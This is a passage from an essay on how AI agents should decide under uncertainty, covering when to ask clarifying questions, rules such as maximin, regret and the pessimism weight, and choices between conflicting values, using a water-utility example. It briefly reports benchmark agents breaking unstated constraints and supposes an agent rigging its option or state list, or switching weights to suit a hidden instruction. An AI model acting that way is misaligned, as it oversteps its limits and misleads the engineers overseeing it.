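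A commentary from Columbia Law School (2025) stresses that this deference has limits and that agencies will sometimes still have to study indirect effects. Refusing a penny map could well fall outside the zone. The Court also did not adopt Vermeule's argument about reasons running out. It relied on the nature of the statute, which it called "purely procedural" (quoted by the American College of Environmental Lawyers). The ruling therefore doesn't settle how much study a court may demand under the Endangered Species Act, which governed the grizzlies.

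### Asking as a purchase

An AI agent gathers information when it runs a search, asks its user a question or hands a decision to a person. Doing so uses computing time, takes up the user's attention or causes delay.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu et al., 2026) turns the standard rule into a procedure for language models. The model lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability. For each question it could ask, it goes through the possible answers, revises the probabilities for each, and calculates how much better its best action would be on average. It then subtracts a penalty for asking and asks the question with the highest remaining value, or acts if no question's value exceeds its penalty. On guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping, the procedure matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions.

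The arithmetic and the difficulty are the same as for the laboratory test. A model that entered a probability of 0.5 for the contaminant would buy the perfect test for 15, but an expert who put the probability at 0.2 would not. The engineers could repeat the calculation at several probabilities across the range to see whether the decision to ask depends on the one the model happened to enter.

*Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) tested a related method on customer-service tasks. Agents that used it earned slightly less reward than agents that could ask freely, and they didn't save their users any effort. This version valued a question by how much it would reveal about the user's needs, without considering whether the answer would improve the agent's action. It may have failed because agents asked questions whose answers didn't affect what they did.

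### Whether agents ask when they should

Several experiments from 2026 removed information from a task and recorded whether agents asked for it. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) used 300 tasks, half in software engineering and half in writing database queries. Each had three to five gaps or contradictions, most of which an agent would discover only after starting work. The agent could ask a simulated person questions, but the person answered only questions about the gaps. The table shows how many tasks each model solved at least once in three attempts.

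| Model | Queries, full information | Queries, must ask | Software, full information | Software, must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

An agent fails the test if it leaves even one gap unresolved, but the models missed many. On database queries, GPT-5.3-Codex asked about only 14% of the gaps. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61%, and 54% of its questions were relevant. On software tasks, no model asked about more than 37%.

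Agents seem especially unlikely to ask about rules. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in four harnesses (the software that manages a model's context and tools) over 20,160 runs, leaving different kinds of information out of the instructions. Agents completed 77% of tasks with full instructions and 14% without a clear goal. Without the constraints, such as which files were off limits, they still completed 77%, but every one of those runs broke a constraint that had been left out.

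The agents received no replies to their questions, so Huang and colleagues substituted results from runs with full instructions to estimate what asking would have achieved. Asking would have raised the agents' success rate from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when the constraints were missing. An agent can keep working without knowing about a prohibition, and it can't estimate the value of asking about a rule if it has no idea that the rule might exist. The utility would do better to tell its agent in advance which valves it must not touch.

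How often agents asked questions depended more on the harness than on the model. Agents asked in 27% of the runs with incomplete instructions in one harness, and in 9 to 11% in the others. Designers can therefore change this behaviour without changing the model.

Asking more questions does not always improve results. Zhang and colleagues gave eight models customer-service tasks with simulated users and measured the burden on the user, counting a question as more burdensome if it was hard to read or not worth asking. On telecom tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per session and gained 5.5 points of reward over not asking, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. At least on this kind of task, one of the strongest current models has become good at choosing what to ask.

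Asking more questions also brought diminishing returns. Limiting agents to three questions reduced the burden on users by 36% and kept 80% of the reward that asking had added. Limiting them to one question reduced the burden by 73% but kept only 49% of the added reward. Questions beyond the third added about 1.8 points of reward for each unit of burden, roughly half the average. A user who would give up more than about two points to avoid a unit of burden is therefore better off with a limit. The experiment can't determine how much the user's attention is worth, so someone has to decide that.

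Telling a model to ask questions sparingly reduced the burden by only 16%. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that instructions alone led models either to ask about every request or to ask questions too vague to recover the missing information. Training seems to work better. When Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for asking relevant questions that covered the missing information, it asked better questions and solved more tasks. The improvement carried over between database query tasks and software tasks.

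### When the answer comes too late or tells the agent nothing

An answer is often worth less once an agent has committed to a course of action. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested this by withholding part of the instructions and supplying it at a chosen point in the run. On one set of short tasks, agents that never learned the goal succeeded at least once in three attempts 40% of the time. Learning it a tenth of the way through raised this to 78%, almost as high as with full instructions. Learning it halfway through raised it only to 44%, and by 70% of the way through, the information no longer helped. On software repairs, however, learning the goal even 90% of the way through raised success from 46% to 71%, perhaps because agents could still revise their code.

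When Gulati and colleagues let models choose whether to ask questions in a separate set of 300 sessions, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The two that asked sent their first question, on average, 43% and 50% of the way through. These models are no longer current, but better models also face the timing problem. If the water utility's engineer reads messages only in the morning, a question sent at night can't inform that night's choice, however well the agent words it.

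Even a prompt reply can be useless. *Asking What Matters* (2026) points out that a clarifying question must concern something that affects the task and that the user can answer. The agent can check this before it asks by considering whether any plausible reply from the engineer would change what it does. A reply could do so if the engineer remembers a similar reading from a chemical spill ten years ago, but not if the engineer has only the agent's table and the same experts' range, because then no reply would contain evidence about the contaminant. Handing the choice to the engineer might still settle it, but the agent would learn nothing from doing so.

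## Choosing a rule when probabilities are unknown

Suppose the agent has nothing useful left to ask and must still choose between treating the water, treating it partially and waiting. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing without probabilities. All are easy to apply to the table for the water example, but they don't all lead to the same choice.

### Four simple rules

Under maximin, a rule associated with the statistician Abraham Wald, the agent chooses the option whose worst result is best. Treating never yields less than 50, while partial treatment can yield 30 and waiting can yield 0, so the agent treats the water. Maximin is attractive because it guarantees a minimum, but an option's better results don't affect the choice, so the agent would still treat the water if waiting were worth 10,000 when the contaminant is harmless.

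Under maximax, the agent compares only the best result of each option. It chooses to wait, because waiting can yield 100, the highest value in the table. Lecture slides from TU Delft (2010) recommend this rule for people who could make large gains, such as those who work with intellectual property. It suits an inventor, who can drop a failed patent and try another, better than a water utility, which can't abandon its customers.

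A third rule, from the statistician Leonard Savage, picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. The regret of an option is how far it falls short of the best available result in the same column. If the contaminant is harmful, the best result is 50, so the regret is 0 for treating, 20 for partial treatment and 50 for waiting. If it is harmless, the best result is 100, and the regrets are 50, 25 and 0. Partial treatment has the smallest maximum regret, 25. The TU Delft slides suggest this rule for elected officials who may have to justify themselves afterwards. The rule suits them because nobody could later show that an agent who chose partial treatment had missed more than 25 points.

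The last of these rules is named after the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. The agent gives every possible state the same probability and calculates each option's expected benefit. Partial treatment has the highest, at 52.5, compared with 50 for each of the others. The argument for the rule is that someone with no reason to think one state more likely than another should treat them alike.

| Option | Worst result | Best result | Largest regret | Average |
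|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat | **50** | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Partial treatment | 30 | 75 | **25** | **52.5** |
| Wait | 0 | **100** | 50 | 50 |

An agent could also settle for an option that is good enough, which economists call satisficing. Schmidtz (1992), in *Rationality within Reason*, treats it as a rule for ending a search by stopping at the first satisfactory option, as a diner might take the first decent meal on a cafeteria line. If the utility considers 25 points satisfactory whatever the contaminant turns out to be, treating and partial treatment both pass, and the agent takes whichever it examines first. If the utility requires 35, only treating passes. The rule is easy to apply, but the choice depends mostly on the threshold, which somebody has to set.

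### The pessimism weight

Maximin and maximax are the extremes of a rule the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed in 1951, which scores each option by a weighted average of its worst and best results. He later published a fuller treatment with Kenneth Arrow. The pessimism weight, a number from 0 to 1, multiplies the worst result, and one minus that weight multiplies the best. In the water case, the arithmetic is the same as for expected benefits, with the pessimism weight in place of the probability of harm, so the agent waits if the weight is below about 0.45, treats partially up to about 0.56, and treats fully above that.

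The two calculations match only because none of these options does worse when the contaminant is harmless. A pessimism weight applies to an option's worst result, whatever the agent believes about the contaminant. Suppose the agent could also import clean water from a neighbouring utility, and that this would be worth 90 if the contaminant is harmful and 0 if it is harmless, because the money would be wasted. If the probability of harm is 0.8, importing has an expected benefit of 72. If the pessimism weight is 0.8, importing scores only 18, because its worst result comes when the contaminant is harmless.

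Hurwicz argued for comparing options only by their best and worst results. M-Phi's *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) reconstructs his argument from four conditions. First, preferences must be consistent from one pair of options to the next. Second, an option must not rank below another if it does at least as well in every state, and it must rank higher if it does better in every state. Third, the ranking must not depend on which state a given result occurs in. Fourth, merging two states must not change the ranking if each option has the same result in both. Anyone who accepts all four conditions must be indifferent between two options with the same best result and the same worst result, whatever their other results.

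That conclusion is hard to accept. Suppose the contaminant might also be harmless but foul-tasting, and the agent can wait with or without warning customers. Both options yield 0 if the contaminant is harmful and 100 if it is harmless and tasteless. If it is harmless but tastes foul, waiting with a warning yields 90 and waiting without one yields 20. Waiting with a warning therefore dominates waiting without one, yet the two options score the same at every pessimism weight.

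### Changing the table

The regret rule and the equal-probability rule have a different defect, which is that redrawing the table can change which option they select. When the agent adds importing to its options, the best result if the contaminant is harmful rises from 50 to 90, so the regret of each existing option in that case rises by 40.

| Option | Regret if harmful | Regret if harmless | Largest regret |
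|---|---|---|---|
| Treat | 40 | 50 | **50** |
| Partial treatment | 60 | 25 | 60 |
| Wait | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Import | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The agent now treats the water fully instead of partially, although it doesn't import any. The switch looks even odder in terms of probabilities. With importing available, full treatment is never the single best option. Partial treatment is better when the probability of harm is below 5/9, importing is better when it is above 5/9, and all three tie at exactly 5/9. So the new option weakens the case for full treatment, yet the regret rule switches to it.

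A defender could reply that regret does depend on which options were available. If the contaminant proves harmful, the engineer will ask why the agent didn't import water, a question that wouldn't have come up before importing was an option. This is a fair account of blame, but it is less convincing as an account of what is good for the people who drink the water, because their benefits from treatment and partial treatment haven't changed.

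The equal-probability rule's recommendation can depend on how the states are divided, even when the agent has learned nothing new about the contaminant. Suppose someone divides "harmful" into "harmful and industrial" and "harmful and natural", with the same benefits in both. The rule now gives each of the three states a probability of one third, which raises the total probability of harm to two thirds. Treating still scores 50, but partial treatment falls to 45 and waiting falls to about 33, so the agent treats. If someone divides "harmless" instead, waiting rises to about 67, so the agent waits.

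Critics often think this refutes the equal-probability rule. Gustafsson (2022) argues in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature* that the objection would also count against every other rule, because every rule violates some plausible principle. His proof uses only three options and three states.

| Option | State A | State B1 | State B2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 1 | 1 |
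| Y | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Z | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Suppose B1 and B2 are two versions of a single state B. Before the split, X gave 2 in A and 1 in B, and Y gave the reverse. If you have no idea which state is likelier, you have no reason to prefer either option, and if splitting a state makes no difference, X and Y are still equally good. Y and Z are also equally good because they differ only in that the results in A and B2 are swapped. X and Z must then be equally good, but Z dominates X.

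The parts of this argument cannot all be accepted, and each rule rejects a different one. Maximin and the pessimism weight can rank a dominated option equal to the one that dominates it. The regret rule can do that too, and its ranking also changes when someone adds an option. The equal-probability rule ranks Z above X, but its rankings depend on how people divide the states.

For someone designing an AI agent, the pessimism weight's main defect matters little, because the engineers' program already discards dominated options. Ties may then fail to carry over from one pair of options to another, as Gustafsson's proof implies, but this is not a problem for an agent that needs only one acceptable option. Sensitivity to the table is more serious when the agent fills in the table itself. An agent whose goal was to treat the water could make the regret rule recommend treatment by listing one more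 option, or make the equal-probability rule recommend it by describing harm in more detail.

### Whether caution comes first

If the utility uses a pessimism weight, it must choose how pessimistic to be. Vermeule argues that no weight is uniquely rational, so an official facing genuine uncertainty may reason from the worst case, the best case or any mixture. He accuses American courts of slipping into maximin because it sounds prudent, and points out that "better safe than sorry" can always be met with "nothing ventured, nothing gained". He reads the grizzly ruling as an example, because the court refused to let the Fish and Wildlife Service assume that the bears would cope without whitebark pine, and so in effect made it assume that they wouldn't.

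Two Supreme Court decisions support his view. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had licensed power plants assuming that stored nuclear waste would release nothing into the environment. Nobody could know whether that would hold over the periods involved. The Court held that the assumption was a policy judgement for the Commission to make, and that judges should be at their "most deferential" when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science.

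From 1978, US federal regulations required agencies to include a worst-case scenario in an environmental impact statement when important information was missing or too expensive to get. Agencies ended up analysing some far-fetched scenarios. In 1986 the government replaced this rule with one requiring agencies to state what information was missing and summarise the credible evidence. The Supreme Court upheld the change in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), and said the old rule had put too much emphasis on "highly speculative harms".

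Both decisions support Vermeule's claim that the law doesn't generally require pessimism, but they give less support to his claim about rationality. As he acknowledges, the Court in *Baltimore Gas* noted that the Commission's other assumptions were conservative overall, and that the optimistic one was partly meant to offset them. *Methow Valley* was about what an agency must analyse, so an agency could leave the worst case out of its report and still choose cautiously.

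Some weights also seem less rational than others. A maximax agent would give up a certain 100 for a gamble between 101 and 0 without knowing the odds, and a maximin agent would refuse to swap a certain 1 for a gamble between 0 and 1,000. Most people would want to avoid both agents. Vermeule's position looks stronger for weights in the middle. There is no obvious reason to prefer 0.4 to 0.6, yet in the water case that difference is enough to move the agent from waiting to treating.

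Defenders of maximin usually limit it to choices that risk catastrophe. The philosopher John Rawls, who relied on it in his theory of justice, thought it fitted cases with three features: the chooser can't rely on probabilities, cares little about gaining more than maximin guarantees, and could hardly accept the alternatives' worst results. Sunstein's *Averting Catastrophe* argues that governments may need maximin when officials lack important information and the worst outcome would be catastrophic.

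The water case meets the first condition only in part, since the experts rule out extreme probabilities. It fails the second because maximin guarantees 50 and waiting could yield twice that. Whether it meets the third depends on what the 0 for waiting represents. If it represents some upset stomachs, there is little reason to use maximin. If it represents deaths, the water utility may feel that no saving on chemicals could make up for them, but then it should question whether 0 was the right number.

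### Aversion to unknown odds

A more general argument for caution doesn't depend on the possibility of disaster. *Decision under Uncertainty* (Hill, 2018) introduces the problem with two urns of black and white balls, one with equal numbers of each and the other with unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the known urn, whether the bet is on black or on white. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) made such choices famous. No single probability of drawing black from the unknown urn can explain both preferences. Preferring the known urn for black implies that black is less than 50% likely in the unknown one, and preferring it for white implies the same of white.

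In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler built a decision rule on this aversion to unknown probabilities. Under their key axiom, which concerns hedging, if you like two uncertain bets equally, you should like a half-and-half mixture of them at least as much, because the mixture may make the result depend less on what you don't know. If an urn holds black and white balls in unknown proportions, half a bet on black and half a bet on white pays the same whichever colour is drawn. An agent that satisfies this and their other axioms considers a set of probabilities, finds each option's lowest expected benefit across the set, and chooses the option whose lowest expected benefit is highest.

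| Probabilities of harm considered | Treat | Partial treatment | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | **50** | 30 | 0 |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | **50** | 39 | 20 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 50 | **52.5** | 50 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 50 | 57 | **60** |

When no probability is ruled out, the rule is the same as maximin. Given the experts' range, the agent still treats the water, but treating beats waiting by a smaller margin. If better evidence narrowed the range to between 0.2 and 0.4, the agent would wait. This is an advantage over maximin, which would have the agent treat the water whatever the experts learned, as long as harm remained possible.

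Vermeule replies that rationality doesn't require aversion to uncertainty, which is an axiom somebody chose. The evidence about people partly supports him, since *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) describes attitudes to unknown odds as varying widely from person to person. An engineer can accept his point and still use the experts' range. If the engineer applies a pessimism weight to each option's lowest and highest expected benefit within that range, instead of to the raw table, the agent waits below about 0.42, treats above about 0.59 and treats partially in between.

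### Disasters on both sides

Caution could have supported either ruling on the lizards, and the same problem arises with catastrophes. Sunstein argued in an earlier article, *The Paralyzing Principle*, that someone who tried to take precautions against every risk would have to rule out every option, because even doing nothing is risky. Vermeule's example is climate change. The economist Martin Weitzman showed that under certain assumptions about how likely extreme warming is, the possibility of catastrophe outweighs every other consideration. But if governments cut economic activity sharply to avoid it, the contraction might lead to equally catastrophic wars.

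If one disaster is worse than the other, maximin still gives an answer here, which is to choose the lesser disaster even if it is nearly certain and the greater one is barely possible. If the disasters are equally bad, maximin produces a tie, and if nobody can compare them, it gives no answer. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, a later article by Sunstein, warns against eliminating the worst case where doing so would impose high risks and costs, give up large benefits or create uncertain risks of its own. Those warnings apply to a lot of actual policy. They leave maximin a sensible but narrow use in preventing a catastrophe when prevention is inexpensive and brings no comparable danger. Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) observes that decision science has no agreed general method for analysing uncertain catastrophes.

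### The Bayesian objection

A Bayesian would say that the search for a rule starts from a mistake, because the agent already has probabilities. This objection rests on a theorem by Savage, who also proposed the regret rule. Suppose an agent can rank any two options, ranks them consistently, and ignores states in which the two options give the same result when comparing them. If its preferences also meet a few technical conditions, it chooses exactly as if it had a probability for every state and were maximising expected utility, where utility measures how much it values each result. For example, if it treats the water when it could have treated it partially, it is acting as if the probability of harm were at least 0.56. On this view, it can state that figure and show the calculation, which gives it a first-order reason.

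An agent that refuses to act on any single probability may harm the people it works for. Suppose the same contaminant appears at three plants. At two, the agent can treat fully or partially, with the usual benefits. At the third, it can treat or import, and importing is worth 100 if the contaminant is harmful and 0 if harmless. An agent that applies maximin at each plant treats at all three.

| Combined choice | If harmful | If harmless |
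|---|---|---|
| Treat at all three plants | 150 | 150 |
| Treat partially at two, import at the third | 160 | 150 |

The agent's choices are dominated, because another combination would have scored 10 points more if the contaminant was harmful and no worse if it was harmless. An agent that used any single probability at all three plants, short of certainty that the contaminant was harmless, would never choose a dominated combination. A defender of maximin can say that the agent should have considered the three plants together, in which case the engineers' program would have removed the dominated combination. But separate copies of the same software may make these choices, each without information about the other plants.

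Schwarz, in *Gustafsson on decision-making under ignorance*, calls all rules for choosing without probabilities "terrible". He imagines that you find a discarded plastic bag in a park and are offered a deal. You will get a million pounds unless the bag contains a red tetrahedron inscribed with the letters "R.H.S." in green ink, in which case you will lose a penny. Under maximin, you should refuse, because the worst outcome of accepting is losing a penny. In Schwarz's view, the rules that give sensible advice do so by tacitly relying on degrees of belief. For example, one version of the equal-probability rule applies only to states between which the evidence is neutral. He thinks this version may well work, but that a person who follows it has simply adopted some probabilities.

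The bag example is a good argument against claims of total ignorance. You know a great deal about what people leave in parks, and on even the most cautious estimate, the tetrahedron is absurdly unlikely. But Schwarz allows that probabilities may be vague or indeterminate, as the experts' range from 0.2 to 0.8 is, so his argument doesn't show that the water agent must assign a single probability.

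Savage's theorem doesn't supply the probability either. It requires an agent's choices to be consistent with one another, but an agent can meet every condition and wait if it starts from 0.3, treat partially if it starts from 0.5, or treat fully if it starts from 0.7. As with the lizard ruling, the arbitrary step is now the choice of starting probability. When people are told to guess the probabilities and then multiply them out, Schmidtz sees no reason to trust the formula with "nothing but question marks to plug into it".

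One can also reject the assumption that the agent can rank any two options. *Decision Theory*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that the assumption holds automatically if a preference is just whatever someone would choose, since they must choose something. The assumption is much more doubtful if a preference is a judgement that one option is better, which is how most philosophers understand it. If the water agent chooses to treat tonight, that doesn't mean it has judged treating to be better than waiting.

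Bayesians have several answers. One is that starting probabilities matter less as evidence accumulates. If one expert starts with a 0.2 probability of harm and another with 0.8, and five independent tests, each right four times in five, all indicate harm, both will end up above 0.99. This doesn't help when no tests are available. Another answer is to find a principled way of choosing the starting probabilities. The M-Phi post aims to do this with something like Hurwicz's rule, though it finds looking only at best and worst cases too restrictive. If that approach succeeded, the probabilities would themselves depend on a choice about how pessimistic to be.

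A starting probability seems worth having even if it is arbitrary. An agent that adopts 0.5 and applies it everywhere has made one arbitrary choice, but its later choices will at least be consistent with each other. A fixed pessimism weight has much the same advantage, although the example of the three plants shows that it doesn't protect against dominated combinations. The Bayesian approach is therefore better for consistency across many linked decisions. The pessimism weight is more transparent, because an agent that reports "the probability is 0.5" may leave the engineer thinking that somebody measured it.

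### Who sets the weight

Someone has to choose the number the agent uses. In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) discuss the closely related question of how willing an AI agent should be to take risks, mostly with known probabilities. In one model they describe, the agent is a proxy that copies its user's attitude to risk. In the other, it is an off-the-shelf tool whose attitude the developer sets or tightly limits.

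The proxy model suits an agent that books restaurants, because the user is the one who has to eat there. It suits the water agent less well, because the user is the utility but its customers drink the water. Clatterbuck and colleagues discuss the philosopher Lara Buchak's principle that, when deciding for people whose attitude to risk you don't know, you should assume the most cautious attitude that is reasonable. For example, a driver who discovers that the back seatbelts are broken needs the passengers' permission to drive them anyway, but doesn't need it to have the belts repaired and arrive late. Clatterbuck and colleagues object that missing a gain can be as bad as suffering a loss, and that anyone who gives losses priority has already assumed a good deal of caution. Caution by the water agent can also harm customers by making them pay for treatment they didn't need.

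A developer may set a higher weight than customers would want, because a reckless agent exposes the developer to lawsuits and bad publicity, whereas an overcautious one mostly costs other people money. But developers can test how an agent performs at each setting. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that developers offer a choice of agents with different attitudes and publish each one's record, such as how many flights a travel assistant's users missed. Preset choices may also work better than having an agent learn its user's attitude. Clatterbuck and colleagues found that people's general descriptions of themselves are more reliable than their choices between lotteries, but such descriptions are too coarse to tune an agent precisely.

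If nobody sets a pessimism weight, the agent will still act with some degree of caution produced by its training. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) gave six models and 100 people tasks in drone navigation, medical triage and investment. They recorded how dangerous each participant judged a situation to be and how boldly the participant then acted. Five of the models ranked in the same order of caution in all three tasks. Grok 4 was the boldest of the six with drones and the most cautious in the other two tasks. The models' risk attitudes also spanned a much narrower range than the people's. The study measured responses to perceived danger, which isn't quite the same as a pessimism weight, but it suggests that a utility could change how cautiously its plants are run just by switching models.

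In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), several small open models chose between a known 50/50 gamble and an urn with unknown proportions. Most of them took the known gamble nearly every time, far more often than people typically do. When the researchers steered the models towards sadness, two of them became less averse to the urn. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues also argue, in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025), that an agent that must stop when its resources run out faces trade-offs that change how it behaves. The water agent's caution shouldn't depend on its mood or on how much of its computing budget is left.

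These are good reasons not to leave the weight to the agent. The water utility is in the best position to set the weight, within limits the developer has tested, because it answers to the people who drink the water and pay for the treatment. Vermeule gives presidents and legislators a similar role, and thinks courts have no special ability to set the weight for agencies.

The utility should set the weight before the agent meets the contaminant. Afterwards, people can propose whichever weight gives the decision they want, such as 0.4 to wait or 0.6 to treat. Vermeule worries about officials who switch between optimism and pessimism to suit their politics, and an agent could do the same to suit a hidden instruction. A weight of 0.6 that the utility adopted last year is just as arbitrary, but nobody can have picked it to justify treating tonight. The adopted weight gives the agent a second-order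 reason that the engineer can check against a written record.

A single weight for every decision would be crude, since a water utility may reasonably be more pessimistic about poisons than about discoloured water. The utility can set a different weight for each class of decision, as long as it also defines the classes beforehand. If it prefers the regret rule, it must also fix the list of options, and if it prefers the equal-probability rule, it must fix the list of states. Otherwise the agent could change which option the rule recommends by changing the list.

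## Choosing when values conflict

The rules in the previous section are for people who don't know how likely the outcomes are. But someone who knows exactly what each option will bring can still lack a deciding reason. Wang thinks Sartre's student was in this position, because he struggled with how to weigh the war effort against his mother's happiness. Choosing between a cheaper holiday in Lisbon and a holiday in Barcelona to see Gaudí's buildings is hard in the same way, though much less depends on it.

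The water agent could face such a choice too. Suppose the laboratory identifies a contaminant and settles every question about its effects. If the agent leaves it in the water, about forty customers will have a mild stomach upset. If the agent treats the water, the treatment chemical will kill most of the fish in a stream below the plant. More research can't determine how many upset stomachs the fish are worth. Whether the agent may simply pick depends partly on why its reasons don't settle the choice, and philosophers disagree about that.

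### Ignorance of which option is better

On the simplest account, either one option is better or the options are exactly equal, but the chooser can't tell which. The student would then be like someone facing two identical doors with a treasure behind one. He could permissibly pick once more thought wasn't worth the effort, though he might pick the worse option.

In *Hard Choices*, Chang (2017) argues against this account, starting with choices in which the chooser can hardly be ignorant. Suppose you taste a lemon sorbet and a slice of apple pie, all that matters is which tastes better to you now, and neither does. Someone then improves the pie by adding whipped cream, but you still don't find it tastier than the sorbet. By the small-improvement test, the sorbet and the original pie were therefore not equally tasty. You also weren't missing any information, since you are the authority on how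 things taste to you. Chang thinks the same could happen with a choice between severe pain for a week and a moderate headache for a year.

Most hard choices aren't about the chooser's own sensations. In these cases, Chang argues, people can be certain enough for practical purposes that neither option is better and that the two aren't equal. How certain they must be depends on the stakes. You can carry on to work if you're fairly sure you turned off the kitchen lights, but you would need to be much surer that you hadn't left your baby in a parked car. This part of the argument is less convincing for the student, because so much depends on his choice. He can be sure that he can't tell which option is better, but so could someone who simply didn't know the answer.

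### Several permissible rankings

Hájek and Rabinowicz, whose work inspired Wang's panel of scoring models, think there may be several permissible rankings rather than a single hidden one. On this view, a traveller who picks Lisbon does nothing wrong, since one of those rankings puts Lisbon first. Wang accepts this for the holiday but thinks a coin toss would be unfitting for the student. Hájek and Rabinowicz's account doesn't explain the difference, because each of the student's options also comes first in some permissible ranking.

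In *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*, Williams defends a related view that does try to explain it. Suppose the overall value of treating the water is a weighted average of its value for customers' health and its value for the stream. Some weights are clearly wrong, such as giving the fish no weight at all. But within a certain range, no fact settles which weights are correct. If some weights in that range favour treating the water and others favour leaving it alone, it is indeterminate which option is best.

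Williams thinks a chooser in this position may take either option but will have reason to feel "angst", a lasting unease about whether the choice was right. A rescuer who can save only one of five people and draws lots is in a dreadful situation, but can take comfort in having done as much as anyone could. The student cannot take that comfort, because on some acceptable weightings he did the wrong thing. The same is true of a traveller who picks Lisbon, but the possible mistake is too small to worry about.

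Chang objects that if it is indeterminate what you should do, you may always choose arbitrarily, which makes hard choices too easy. The appeal to angst partly answers this by explaining why someone shouldn't pick lightly in a grave case. But it mainly describes how the chooser should feel, and a designer needs to know what the agent should do.

### Options on a par

Chang herself thinks the options in a hard choice are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. She distinguishes these relations by whether the difference in value between two options has any size and whether it favours one of them. When one option is better, the difference has a size and favours that option. When they are equally good, the difference is zero. When they are on a par, the difference has a size but favours neither. Sorbet and pie are on a par because they give pleasure in very different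 ways, yet neither is more pleasant overall.

Chang uses "incommensurable" more narrowly than Wang does, for options that no common unit can measure. Such options can be easy to rank. No unit measures both a slice of pie and a lifetime's achievement, but the achievement clearly contributes more to a good life. She also distinguishes parity from incomparability, in which no comparison holds. She thinks reason cannot guide a choice between incomparable options, so a person can only plump for one.

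On Chang's account, you may flip a coin between equally good options but not between options on a par. When options are on a par, you can commit to one. Someone torn between careers in law and philosophy can put their will behind the intellectual excitement of philosophy, and this gives them a reason they didn't have before. They may then have most reason to become a philosopher. Another person with the same options might commit to financial security and have most reason to become a lawyer. Chang doesn't think people can create reasons for anything they like, including murder, because the reasons they already have limit what a commitment can do.

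One worry about this view is that a person could justify any choice afterwards by saying they had committed to it. A commitment is an act of will that can be private, so an outsider can't tell it from an excuse unless the person recorded it before choosing. A second worry is that Chang also considers it rational to drift into an option without committing, perhaps because it is the easiest path or will please one's parents. If drifting is rational, it is hard to see why flipping a coin isn't, since neither the drifter nor the coin-flipper exercises their will. Chang could reply that someone who flips a coin between two very different careers treats them as interchangeable. That is a fair point about careers, but Wang sees nothing wrong with flipping a coin to choose between Lisbon and Barcelona.

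### Why a coin suits the holiday and not the student

The size of the stakes can't be the whole explanation, because it is rational to pick between the two doors even when the treasure is enormous. Nobody standing at the doors can learn anything by thinking longer, but the student might. He could remember a promise to his mother or realise that he mainly wants to escape from home, and a few more days of thought are a small burden compared with what depends on his decision. For the traveller, the same effort could be more trouble than a better holiday would be worth.

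The student may also have a reason to make up his mind, even if that reason favours neither option. *Choosing, Picking, and Reason to Choose* (2025) argues that picking seems wrong in hard cases partly because of a second-order "reason to choose", which can lie in the choice itself. For example, the student's mother might accept his leaving after he had thought it through, but feel insulted to learn that he had tossed a coin.

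These explanations suit a person who will live with the result. The water agent isn't deciding what kind of life to lead, and its agonising wouldn't help the customers or the fish. If anyone owes the customers a serious decision, it is the utility. So in a grave case, the objection to picking is mainly a reason for people to decide, and less a reason for the agent to imitate the student.

In less serious cases, an agent acting for one person can often go by what that person likes. In *When Reasons Run Out*, Kay discusses Ann, who likes vanilla ice cream and detests chocolate, although neither flavour is objectively better. Some philosophers hold that her liking vanilla is itself a reason to choose it. Kay argues that even those who deny this can call her choice rational, because rationality permits her to choose what she favours when her reasons don't settle the matter.

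Chang criticises a similar idea from the philosopher Joseph Raz, who thinks that wanting a pear can make it rational to choose the pear over an incomparable banana. She replies that if the want was relevant, the chooser already took it into account when comparing the fruit, and that bringing in an irrelevant want changes the question. Kay's version may escape this objection, because the liking never counts as a reason. On either view, a travel agent whose user leans towards Lisbon has good grounds to book Lisbon. But if training has given the water agent a leaning towards treating the water, that leaning doesn't give it good grounds to do so, because other people drink the water.

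### Changing one's own objectives

If nobody is available to decide about the fish, the agent might try to settle the question by deliberating further. Wang says a chooser resolves a hard choice only by coming to prefer one option through deliberation, without learning new facts. People do this by rethinking what they want. If the student deliberated and joined the Free French, he would have made himself someone who puts the war first, and Wang thinks this would give his decision a significance a coin toss would lack.

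An AI agent can easily end up with an option by drawing one at random, using a single score, or dropping all but one of the models on Wang's panel. None of these methods would resolve the choice in Wang's sense, because the agent would still have no preference that came from deliberation. To form one, it would have to change its own objectives, and Wang knows of no technology that lets an agent do this as people do. He calls this the Resolution Problem.

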